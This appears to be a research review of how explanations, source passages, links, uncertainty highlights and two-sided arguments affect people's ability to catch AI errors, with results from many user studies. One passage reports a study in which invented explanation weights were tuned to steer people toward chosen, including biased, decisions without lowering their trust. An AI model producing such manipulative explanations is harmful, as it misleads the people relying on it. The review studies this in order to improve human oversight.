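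Personality is also hard to use for deciding who should see explanations. In another experiment, Cau and Spano (2025) found that when the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of individual predictions reduced overreliance among people who don't particularly enjoy effortful thinking but increased it among those who do. However, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found only marginal correlations between overreliance and personality traits, including this one. People's tendency to overrely was stable throughout that study, so software could estimate it from their first few decisions instead of from a questionnaire.

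Another approach is to design explanations around what a person is likely to get wrong. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested such explanations on 628 people. Compared with explanations that only justified the AI's choice, they improved people's ability to decide without the AI and did not reduce accuracy with it. Better unaided judgement should make the AI's errors easier to notice, although it is a different outcome from catching them.

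Some newer work on personalisation measures whether people notice it. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), a language model wrote explanations of task plans for readers with different expertise, and participants matched about half of the explanations from a construction project to the intended reader. This result does not show whether readers would catch a faulty plan. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), which studies personalised advice from chatbots, argues for measuring people's opinions of an AI separately from its effect on their decisions. It cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as AI, but the label did not change their accuracy or their reliance on the advice.

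People's opinions of explanations can also fail to reflect a large influence on their decisions. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, trained a small neural network to predict how people would respond to a given prediction and set of feature weights. They then started from random weights and adjusted them until the network predicted that people would make a target decision. The only link to the model being explained was that the weights had to add up in favour of its answer.

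When the chosen decision statistically combined human and AI judgements, the invented weights improved people's accuracy on three of four tasks, compared with LIME and a similar method called SHAP. The combined decision was usually more accurate than either judgement alone, but software that already has a better answer could display it directly. When Li and Yin instead chose decisions that were biased by sex, race or political leaning, people's decisions became significantly less fair on three of the four tasks. In both cases, people rated the invented explanations as no less transparent, useful or trustworthy than the real ones.

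## Highlighting evidence and citing sources for an answer

The text highlights described so far mark words that readers already have in front of them. When an AI answers a factual question, it can instead show people a passage they haven't seen, from an encyclopedia or a web page. This can make the answer much quicker to check. For example, to check where Albert Einstein was born, someone could read one highlighted sentence about his birth instead of finding and reading a biography.

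*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses two examples to show that the same kind of highlighting can be conclusive for one task and not for another. The first is the question of where Einstein was born. If the highlighted text in a trusted source says Ulm, the reader can accept the answer and ignore the rest of the article. The second is a film review that begins by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. Highlighting the praise can't settle whether the review is positive, because that depends on how the reviewer weighs the praise against the complaints.

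Even for a factual question, a passage shows that an answer is correct only if it supports the answer and comes from a reliable source. The table shows three ways an AI might answer the question about Einstein. The third source is invented.

| AI's answer | Passage shown with it | What a careful reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ulm | An encyclopedia gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | The answer is right |
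| Munich | The same encyclopedia describes the family's move to Munich in 1880 | The passage mentions Munich but doesn't support the answer |
| Munich | An unreliable website gives Munich as his birthplace | The passage supports the answer, but the source may be wrong |

Someone who only looks for the word "Munich" will accept both wrong answers. A careful reader can see from the encyclopedia passage itself that it is not about Einstein's birth. Detecting the website's mistake takes longer, because the reader has to know that the site is unreliable or compare it with another source. Even when a passage doesn't support an answer, the answer may still be right, since there may be better evidence elsewhere.

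### Early gains on trivia and factual questions

One of the first positive results came from Quizbowl, a trivia game in which a question appears one word at a time and the clues get easier. Players can interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer. They earn ten points for a right answer and lose five for interrupting with a wrong one. *What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) gave players a computer teammate that searched Wikipedia and old quiz questions for the closest match and guessed its subject.

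The combination of help that players saw varied by question and could include the computer's top ten guesses with scores, snippets from the documents it had found, and highlights on words shared by the question and the documents. The analysis covered 30 Quizbowl enthusiasts, who answered 1,983 questions, and 30 novices from a crowdwork site, who answered 600.

After adjusting for player skill and question difficulty, snippets helped novices most and highlights helped experts most. Experts also got an added benefit from seeing highlights and snippets together, perhaps because the highlights made it easier to compare the two texts. Novices did not, possibly because they had too much to read.

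In one case, the question described an essay whose author had refused to pay a poll tax because of the Mexican-American War, and the snippet described Henry David Thoreau doing so. Three experts who saw the snippet correctly answered "Civil Disobedience" before half of the question had appeared. The first expert to answer correctly without the snippet had seen 72% of the question.

Relevant evidence could also mislead. Another question asked who wrote a book with a preface titled "Ad Lectorem", and the computer correctly guessed Copernicus. The snippet shown as evidence described the preface to Copernicus's book as "not actually by him", and three experts rejected the guess.

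Novices interrupted much later than experts without help but at about the same point with it, although novices were less accurate. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the computer too much, while experts could ignore its bad suggestions. But only the experts played against opponents, so skill may not fully explain the difference. The experiment also measured how often players answered correctly, rather than how often they rejected the computer's wrong guesses. The snippets came with the name of the top guess, so some of their benefit may have come from knowing the guess.

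González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) measured error detection directly in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*. Their system searched Wikipedia for short answers to questions that people had typed into Google. Each of 525 crowd workers accepted or rejected 40 of its answers, about half of which were wrong. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one.

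Some workers heard the answers, as they would from a voice assistant, and others read them on a screen. One group heard only the answer, and another also heard the system's confidence. Other groups got the answer, the confidence, the title of the Wikipedia article and, as evidence, either the sentence that contained the answer or the whole passage around it. Another spoken group heard a one-sentence summary of the passage written by the researchers.

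| What people got | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | All judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken answer and confidence | 76% | 60% | 68.1% |
| Spoken, with a sentence of evidence | 85% | 66% | 75.6% |
| On screen, with a sentence of evidence | 81% | 68% | 74.7% |
| On screen, with a paragraph of evidence | 85% | 70% | 77.6% |

The first column of percentages is calculated from the other two, given that half of the answers were wrong. People who got evidence accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. This is a clearer success than most of the image experiments.

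Length mattered more for listeners than for readers. People who heard the whole passage, which took 30 to 40 seconds, judged 70.4% of answers correctly, significantly fewer than people who heard one sentence. Nearly two-thirds of those who heard the passage found it too long, while over 85% of those who read it thought its length was right. People who read the passage also did slightly better than people who read one sentence, but not significantly. Listeners scored only 71.3% with the researchers' summary, which was as short as the single sentence but contained more information.

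The experiment probably overstates how well evidence works in ordinary use because it excluded questions where the system was right but its passage failed to justify the answer. This made weak evidence a more reliable sign of error than it would normally be. No group read the answer and confidence on a screen without evidence, so the two screen groups have no direct baseline.

González and colleagues also examined the wrong answers that misled people. In 60% to 65% of these cases, the passage only made the answer seem plausible. For example, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents, and its evidence described him as a Portuguese priest and friar. In another 30% to 35%, the passage shared words with the question. For example, when asked how many teams play in baseball's National League, the system answered 30. Its passage began "A total of 30 teams play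 in the National League", but went on to include the American League and give 15 teams for each. Many people accepted 30, although the right answer was in the same sentence.

The researchers suggest that evidence worked here because it gave people information they didn't have.

### Links that most people leave closed

Language models usually justify their answers in prose, and some also link to sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the two separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 people in the United States eight questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw responses from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some responses included an explanation written by ChatGPT, three links from the AI search engine Perplexity, or both.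 Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With explanation and links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| All judged correctly | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, right or wrong. Links helped people accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. But people who saw links without an explanation still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers. The researchers had chosen unusually deceptive questions, which fewer than half of the people in a pilot test got right, so errors on ordinary questions may be easier to catch.

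Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one for all four questions that had them. People opened a link in 318 of 1,232 cases, about a quarter. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link rejected its answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who left the links closed and 19.5% for people who had no links. Those who chose to open links may have been more careful anyway, so the links don't necessarily account for all of the difference. People spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.1 minutes when they didn't.

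People who opened a link still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the pages were relevant and mostly accurate. One reason may be that a link leads to a whole page rather than to the facts needed to check the answer. For the answer about Brazil, a reader might have to find two population figures and divide one by the other.

Links also made answers seem better supported, whether or not people opened them. When a wrong answer came with links but no explanation, people left the links closed 72% of the time, but they rated the AI's justification 3.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.8 for a wrong answer without links. They were also more confident in their own final answer (5.4 compared with 4.9). Some participants wrote that having sources made answers more credible. Another 29 wrote that they had gone against the AI's answer when it had no sources.

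This trust is risky when the sources don't support the answer. All the links in the experiment led to real, relevant pages, but when Kim, Vaughan and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT in a preliminary study, some links were broken or led to pages without the relevant information. The same paper cites a 2023 evaluation of popular AI search engines that often found inaccurate citations and unsupported statements. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2025 studies that found misleading citations were still common in AI search engines and language models.

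How often this happens will vary with the model, the search engine and the subject, so a designer should audit a sample of citations from the system that people will use. The auditor has to find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the exact claim. Checking only that each link works and leads to a page on the right topic isn't enough, because the passage about Einstein's move to Munich would pass that test.

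A written explanation can reveal an error by contradicting itself. Three of the experiment's 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. In one, ChatGPT argued that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance on just three questions, so something else about those questions could explain the difference.

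### Putting the passage beside the claim

Other tools show the relevant source passage next to each claim, so the reader doesn't have to open the source and search it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied this in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, using tables of facts that an AI had extracted from documents. Researchers use such tables to compile data from scientific papers, and lawyers use them to search large collections of evidence.

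Participants judged entries taken from three news articles about endangered animals. The entries gave details such as where a study took place, what technology it used and what it found. On average, 30% of them were wrong. One group checked the entries against the whole article. Another saw three paragraphs from the article, which a standard search method chose for sharing words with the entry. A third group saw a written explanation from a language model.

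People worked faster with either the paragraphs or the explanations than with the whole article. Those who saw the paragraphs judged the entries about as accurately as those who had the whole article. Those who saw explanations accepted more entries and were less likely to detect errors. The researchers had told the language model to justify every entry, but for wrong entries it sometimes produced an argument against the entry instead.

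The paragraphs work well for simple facts. Suppose the AI places a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. The search will still return three paragraphs, but the reader can see that none of them puts the study in Alberta.

Complicated entries take more work to check because a reader has to check each part separately. In one article, feeding predators had reduced attacks on nests from 53% to 22% and increased the number of chicks per hen by 130%. The wrong entry correctly named the feeding programme but credited it with a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings. Irons and colleagues found preliminary evidence that overreliance was worse for complex entries, and suggest giving people the full document for these.

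Extracts can also keep readers from noticing what an answer leaves out. A list of threats to an animal may be accurate but omit the main one, and the reader won't notice if the search finds only paragraphs about the listed threats. Irons and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people given extracts worked faster than people who searched the full text, but missed more key information. This danger is probably greater in long documents than in these short articles, though extracts also save the most time in long documents.

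Newer tools apply the same idea to longer texts. *FACTS&EVIDENCE* (2025) splits AI-written text into individual claims and shows evidence from the web for each one. It takes 30 seconds to a minute to process five to seven sentences. *RefVerifier* (2026) looks up the papers cited in a scientific manuscript and judges whether they support the claims that cite them. In its live tests, manuscripts typically contained about 60 such claims and took a median of 11 minutes to process, or roughly ten seconds per claim. Retrieving the cited papers usually took most of that time.

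These times cover only the software's work, not the time readers need to examine the evidence. Both tools also give verdicts, which have to be accurate if readers are going to rely on them. In tests, the verdicts from *FACTS&EVIDENCE* were more accurate than those from strong alternatives, but that doesn't guarantee that readers will catch more errors.

### Highlights that make wrong answers more convincing

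Highlights can link each step of an AI's reasoning to the facts it uses, but Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues found that this made errors harder to catch. They studied chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. In their version, the model repeats the question and marks the key facts in it, then marks where its answer uses each fact. The reader sees both sets of marks as coloured highlights.

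Sixty-three students judged a language model's answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions, with up to two minutes for each. The questions came from a pool in which half of the answers were wrong. One group saw the answers with highlights, and the other saw the same text without them.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
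| Right answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |

With highlights, students worked about 25% faster and accepted more right answers, but they missed 45% of the errors instead of 28%. At these rates, highlights reduce overall accuracy from about 75.5% to 69.7% if half of the answers are wrong, as in the experiment.

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues point out that language models are usually right, and estimate that highlights would improve people's accuracy on complete datasets. By the formula from the beginning of this report, highlights would improve accuracy when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, then in every 100 answers, highlights would lead people to accept about five more right answers and miss nearly two more errors. This might be acceptable if the goal is to speed up routine work, but not if it is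 to help people catch errors.

A likely reason is that the highlights show where the model got its facts but not whether it used them correctly. Suppose a question asks how many friends can each get 3 sweets from a bag of 12, and the model multiplies the numbers instead of dividing them, getting 36. It can correctly highlight both 12 and 3, because both come from the question. The mistake is in the multiplication, which has no source to link to. A reader who can trace both numbers to the question may feel that the answer has been checked.

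### Highlighting the doubtful parts

Highlights can also point to the parts of an answer that most need checking. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, tested this with people who had to choose whichever of two cars had more cargo space for its length.

Their first experiment showed why a warning might be useful. Ninety people made five car comparisons, using either an ordinary search engine or a search tool based on the language model GPT-3.5. The language model cut the time per comparison from 3.4 minutes to 1.6, and the two groups were about equally accurate on the first four comparisons. The fifth included a Toyota 4Runner, for which the model tended to give the wrong cargo space. On that comparison, 47% of the people using the model chose the right car, compared with 93% of those using the search engine.

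*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an earlier version of the same paper, explains that the model usually gave the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. The figure was suspiciously small for such a large car, but nobody who saw it asked the tool to check.

In the second experiment, all 120 people used a language model, this time GPT-3, which reported the probability it had assigned to each number it produced. One group saw numbers with a probability of 50% or less in red, another saw these in red and the rest in green, and a third saw no colours. On a misleading comparison, 26% of people without colours chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. Accuracy on two easier comparisons was high in all three groups.

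The colours worked mainly by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people who began the misleading comparison by asking the tool for the full answer, 15 of 31 with colours asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 without. On an easier comparison, where the first answer was right, only 5 of 24 people with colours asked one, so people did most of their extra checking where it was needed.

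But the researchers had made the warning unusually reliable. They gave GPT-3 the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the misleading comparison. This made the error likely to appear in red and a second query likely to correct it. An ordinary model may assign high confidence to a wrong number and repeat it when asked again. Each person also saw only one misleading comparison. The result shows that people respond to a good warning, but designers still have to find one that appears when the answer is wrong.

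People who saw the colours were also more likely to complain that the tool gave no sources. With a warning, readers know where to look, but they still need something to check the number against.

### Choosing how to show the evidence

For a factual answer, the results favour quoting the relevant passage and adding a link to the full source. Most people won't open a link, and those who do may not find the right part of the page. None of these experiments compared quotations with links for the same answers, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The software should copy the quotation directly from the source, because a language model that writes the quotation may change or invent it. Readers still need the link to see the context and judge whether the source is reliable. Where mistakes could do serious harm, a second independent source would help people catch the kind of error found on the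 invented website. In the experiment by González and colleagues, between 20% and 45% of the people who received evidence and gave useful feedback asked for more than one source.

A short paragraph is a reasonable default length for evidence shown on a screen. It usually includes enough context to show when a sentence is about something else, as in the baseball example. People in two experiments also used paragraphs successfully. A voice assistant should read out one sentence and offer more on request. For answers that combine several facts or are presented as complete lists, people should also have the full document open.

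The passage should be next to the claim it supports. If an AI-written paragraph contains five claims and ends with three links, the reader has to work out which link belongs to which claim. Highlighting the important words in the passage may also help. Quizbowl experts benefited from this, and in the question-answering study, requests for highlighting made up 40% of the feedback from people who read full paragraphs. But the highlighted words should include whatever decides the question. In the National League example, highlighting "30 teams" would make the error more convincing, while highlighting "15 teams in each league" would expose it.

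Adding a persuasive explanation may undo some of the benefit of showing the passage. When Kim, Vaughan and colleagues added explanations to answers with links, people rejected fewer wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, likewise found that one-sided explanations made people more likely to accept answers they couldn't check, whether right or wrong.

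The software should display a message such as "no supporting passage found" beside any claim for which it finds no support. Many search methods return the closest passages even if none is relevant, and people may assume that a passage supports the claim because it is shown. A separate program can compare each claim with its passage and trigger the message, as *RefVerifier* does for scientific references. The designer should test this program on known errors and count how many it misses, because readers may take a claim without a warning to be right.

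## Showing evidence without a verdict, or arguments on both sides

An AI fact-checker usually produces search results, quotations, some reasoning and a verdict, but a designer doesn't have to show all of them. Leaving out the reasoning and the verdict keeps people from simply adopting the AI's conclusion. Showing an argument for each possible answer also does this.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared both approaches with an ordinary explanation. In the study, 80 online workers, split into five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims. Other workers had written the claims from Wikipedia pages, aiming to fool readers, and half of the claims were false.

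One group saw only the claims. A second also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search model ranked as most relevant. A third saw a one-sided explanation, a short text in which ChatGPT, given the same ten paragraphs, stated a verdict and its reasons. A fourth saw a two-sided explanation, with one ChatGPT paragraph arguing that the claim was true and another arguing that it was false. The fifth saw the Wikipedia paragraphs and the one-sided explanation.

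People judged 59% of the claims correctly without help, 73% with the Wikipedia paragraphs and 74% with the one-sided explanation. The explanation was also faster, taking 1.01 minutes per claim compared with 2.53 for the paragraphs. But ChatGPT's verdict was wrong for 22% of the claims, and on those the explanation made people's judgments worse.

| What people saw besides the claim | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
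|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanations | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than chance. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT. Those who caught the error had most often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself.

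The Wikipedia paragraphs avoided this harm, but they helped mainly with claims that ChatGPT had judged correctly. On claims it had misjudged, people with paragraphs did only five points better than people with no help, which could easily be chance in groups of 16. Both ChatGPT and the people did worse when the search had missed part of the evidence.

Adding the explanation to the paragraphs did not give people the benefits of both. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they probably read the paragraphs, but they were right on only 43% of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, compared with 54% with the paragraphs alone. The drop is not statistically reliable, but Kim, Vaughan and colleagues saw a change in the same direction when they added explanations to links.

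Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found no such harm. Their 208 participants saw an AI's verdict on eight claims and could open two evidence documents on the same screen. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants then chose between using the verdict and doing more research. They used 36% of the wrong verdicts when they had no explanation, 39% when the AI justified its verdict and 32% when it explained its level of certainty. These differences were not significant. But explanations did reduce how much people read. Only 55% to 57% of people with an explanation opened every document, compared with 83% of people without one. Everyone had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence itself helped. Choosing to do more research is also easier than declaring the AI wrong.

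### Removing the AI's conclusions

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reports the most thorough test of evidence-only assistance. The test used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users. Three trained raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth.

The researchers trained a model to check the sentences. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, writes reasoning about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence. Sentences had 33 usable runs on average. If 20 of those runs gave the verdict "accurate" and 13 gave "inaccurate",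 the final verdict would be "accurate" with a confidence of 61%.

Jain and colleagues gave people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower and let the AI decide the rest, a form of hybridisation. The AI judged 87.7% of all the sentences correctly, while online workers without help averaged 75.1%, so asking them to check everything would have made little sense. But on the 280 low-confidence sentences, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the workers.

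They then tested which parts of the AI's output helped people with the uncertain sentences, using ten separate groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without AI help, eight saw different selections from the output, and one saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. Everyone could search the web. The table shows four groups. The figures marked "about" are calculated from other published results.

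| What people saw | Correct when the AI's verdict was right | Correct when the AI's verdict was wrong | All judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Two complete outputs with opposite verdicts | about 69% | about 59% | 64.9% |

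Evidence-only assistance, the second row, was the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. The quotations seem to have mattered most, because people who saw only the search results scored 68.7%, about the same as people without help.

Evidence-only assistance reliably helped people only on sentences that the AI had judged correctly. On sentences the AI had misjudged, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 64.0%, but this rise was not significant, and the true effect could be several points in either direction. So the assistance did not clearly make people better at catching the AI's errors than they were alone. It did better than the usual design, which also shows the AI's reasoning and verdicts. With that design, people caught about 45% of the errors instead of 64%.

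Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence may be useful even when the verdict is wrong, since the AI can find good sources and then misread them. They split the results by whether the final verdict was right, so they couldn't test this directly.

Showing the AI's conclusions raised accuracy from 79% to 86% where the AI was right, so whether to withhold them depends on how often it is right. At the rates in the table, showing everything gives higher overall accuracy once the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. It was right on only 60.5% of the uncertain sentences, so hiding its conclusions was better there. If people review every case, including the easy ones, showing the conclusions might improve overall accuracy while still making people worse at detecting the AI's errors.

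People overrelied on the AI's help despite warnings and bonuses. Every version of the help carried a notice that it could be misleading. In a further test, people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Without AI help, the bonus raised their accuracy on items the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, a barely significant gain. But people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts overrelied on them as much as before. Larger bonuses did reduce overreliance in the maze experiments. The difference may be that someone who tries harder at fact-checking just reads a persuasive argument more carefully.

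### How the combination reached 91.3%

The ten groups had produced too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the evidence-only condition with 264 people. The majority vote was now right on 84.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences. The AI's overall accuracy implies that it was right on about 92.4% of the other 1,638. Together that makes

(1,638 × 92.4% + 280 × 84.5%) ÷ 1,918 ≈ 91.2%,

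which matches the published 91.3% apart from rounding. The AI alone scored 87.7%, and the combination of the AI with unaided people had scored 89.3%. People thus contributed a gain of 3.6 points by judging fewer than 15% of the sentences.

This is a rare case of complementary performance on a realistic task where the AI is better than people overall. However, the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so accuracy might be slightly lower on new sentences.

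It's less clear that the evidence caused the last two points of improvement, from 89.3% to 91.3%. The unaided ratings came from the first round of the study, when the workers were new to the task. The evidence-only ratings came later, and earlier participants could return. Practice could have produced some of the improvement, and results from the next round suggest it did.

### The benefit disappeared as people improved

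In the final round, Jain and colleagues drew on the same pool of workers and tested an unaided group at the same time as three groups with AI help. Unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the uncertain sentences, it was 74.1%, up from 67.3% when the ten groups were tested.

Showing people only the evidence no longer made a significant difference. The AI combined with unaided people scored 90.3%, and the AI combined with people who saw the evidence scored 90.5%, a gap of about four sentences. Both combinations still beat the AI alone by more than two and a half points. Showing people everything, including the AI's confidence, now lowered their accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

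The best estimate is that the evidence added close to zero for experienced raters. Perhaps it had helped beginners by sparing them a bad search, while experienced raters could find the same pages themselves.

Practice is only one possible explanation for the improvement. The study compared different rounds of a shared pool and did not follow individuals, so the improvement may reflect weaker raters dropping out. Some of the workers had also done fact-checking for other teams. The pace also fell, from 25 ratings an hour in the first round to an average of 13 across the four groups in the last. Three of those groups had AI output to read, which takes time, but greater care may also explain some of the improvement.

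Using an AI does not necessarily give people the right kind of practice. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that conversations with an AI corrected people's false beliefs but did not make them better at later judging new misinformation alone. A designer who tests evidence-only assistance on beginners should therefore test it again on people who have done the job for some weeks, and compare them with an unaided group working at the same time.

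### Evidence for and against each option

Decisions that don't depend on a quotable fact need another form of evidence. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which the user picks a possible answer and the software lists the evidence for and against it. The software needn't recommend anything.

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built a version of this approach for judging whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. It gives each feature of the house a weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the feature's frequency among houses in one price class divided by its frequency among all other houses. If 60% of high-priced houses have excellent construction, compared with 20% of other houses, excellent construction has a weight of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.2) = 1.1 in favour of "high". If 10% of high-priced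 houses and 30% of the others are very old, being very old has a weight of −1.1, so the two features cancel out in a house that has both.

People who saw the weights for all three prices, but no prediction, made better decisions and overrelied less than people who saw the prediction and the evidence for it. They also rejected slightly more of the model's correct predictions. They could usually have worked out the prediction by adding up the weights for each price, because the three prices were equally common in the data.

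Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked participants to estimate how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income, given 20 facts about the person. In the evaluative version, participants could press one button to see the evidence in favour and another to see the evidence against. Their estimates were not significantly better than those of the other groups, and they engaged only superficially with the evidence.

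Having to press a button may have discouraged people, and four cases gave them little chance to learn a new tool. The "evidence" also gave them no new facts, because it was feature attributions sorted into two lists. Le and colleagues used similar information successfully, so the lack of new facts can't be the whole explanation.

### Two-sided arguments about exam problems

Palod and colleagues tested two-sided arguments on people who had little chance of checking the answers any other way. They showed high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and could earn 25 cents for each correct judgement.

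There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the problem and the answer. Each of the other four also saw the model's full reasoning trace (its chain of thought), a summary of the trace, a separately written justification, or two lists of reasons, one for why the answer might be right and one for why it might be wrong.

The paper reports the acceptance rate for right answers and the overall accuracy of people's judgements. Because half of the answers were wrong, the rejection rate for wrong answers is twice the overall accuracy minus that acceptance rate. With two-sided arguments, people therefore rejected 2 × 60.4 − 67.7 = 53.1% of wrong answers.

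| What people saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | All judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 46.7% | 53.8% |
| Justification | 75.0% | 41.6% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 64.6% | 47.8% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 44.8% | 60.4% |
| Two-sided arguments | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% |

People who saw arguments on both sides rejected more wrong answers than any other group. They accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as people who saw only the answer, so they weren't more suspicious in general, but more of the answers they accepted were right.

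However, the study is too small to establish this. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so although the observed gain over the answer alone was six points, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 20. The paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons. Reliably detecting a true gain of six points would take roughly 240 people per group if each judged four wrong answers. The acceptance rates for wrong answers that the paper reports directly also differ by about a point from those implied by the table, which is enough to erase the small gap between the reasoning trace and the answer alone.

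Two-sided arguments and the full reasoning trace produced the same overall accuracy in Palod and colleagues' study, so the figures don't support their conclusion that two-sided arguments were the only format that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the trace were more inclined to accept any answer, so they made fewer mistakes on right answers and more on wrong ones. Two-sided arguments still look better if missed errors are the main worry.

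The arguments may also make people who don't need them less accurate. When participants said they knew the answer immediately, they judged the AI correctly 80% of the time with its answer alone and 61.5% of the time with two-sided arguments. The second figure seems to come from only about 13 judgements, so this is weak evidence.

### Why people also reject right answers

In the DeepMind experiment, people who saw the two opposing outputs, which worked like a debate with one turn per side, did slightly worse than people without AI help. This was true whether the AI's usual verdict was right or wrong, but neither difference was significant. Jain and colleagues think people may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as the next longest kind of help. The researchers also had not trained the model to argue for both sides.

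The two studies' results may differ partly because their baselines did. The exam participants who saw no arguments did little better than chance, so almost any information could have helped them. The fact-checkers could search the web and were right two-thirds of the time without AI help. They were also judging the sentences on which the AI's own runs had split almost evenly, so there were probably plausible arguments for both sides. Each argument came with quotations, but these evidently didn't settle which side was right.

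In all three experiments, people rejected more wrong answers but also accepted fewer right ones when they saw two-sided arguments instead of one-sided explanations. Rejection of wrong answers rose by 21 points in the study by Si and colleagues, about 11 in the exam study and about 14 in the DeepMind study. Acceptance of right answers fell by 14, 7 and about 17 points, respectively. With two-sided arguments, people can't just copy a verdict, so they follow the model less often whether it is right or wrong.

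The second argument also gives people a reason to reject every answer, including correct ones. In the exam study's published example, the model solved an integral correctly. The reasons against its answer were mistakes it could have made but hadn't, such as misusing a symmetry rule or getting a sign wrong. A reader who knows calculus can dismiss these objections, but the participants mostly couldn't.

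Some false arguments contradict themselves. In the study by Si and colleagues, ChatGPT argued against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons by stating that it has 14, which supports the claim. Other false arguments are harder to detect. For the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third for games won, ChatGPT wrote that he ranks third when arguing for the claim and fifth when arguing against it. Readers can't tell from these two arguments which rank is right, but they could from a line in a record book.

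When people explained their decisions, 42% of the explanations were about which side was more convincing. In another 27%, people said both sides supported the same answer, which happened because ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for its assigned position. People would not have this clue if the model were better at defending false claims.

Two-sided explanations are less worthwhile when the AI is more accurate. At the rates found by Si and colleagues, they give higher overall accuracy than one-sided explanations only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, in every 100 answers they help people catch about two more errors but lead them to reject between 12 and 13 more right answers. That is worthwhile only if missing an error does at least six times as much harm as rejecting a right answer. Like evidence-only assistance, two-sided explanations are probably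 most useful in the minority of cases where the AI has low confidence.

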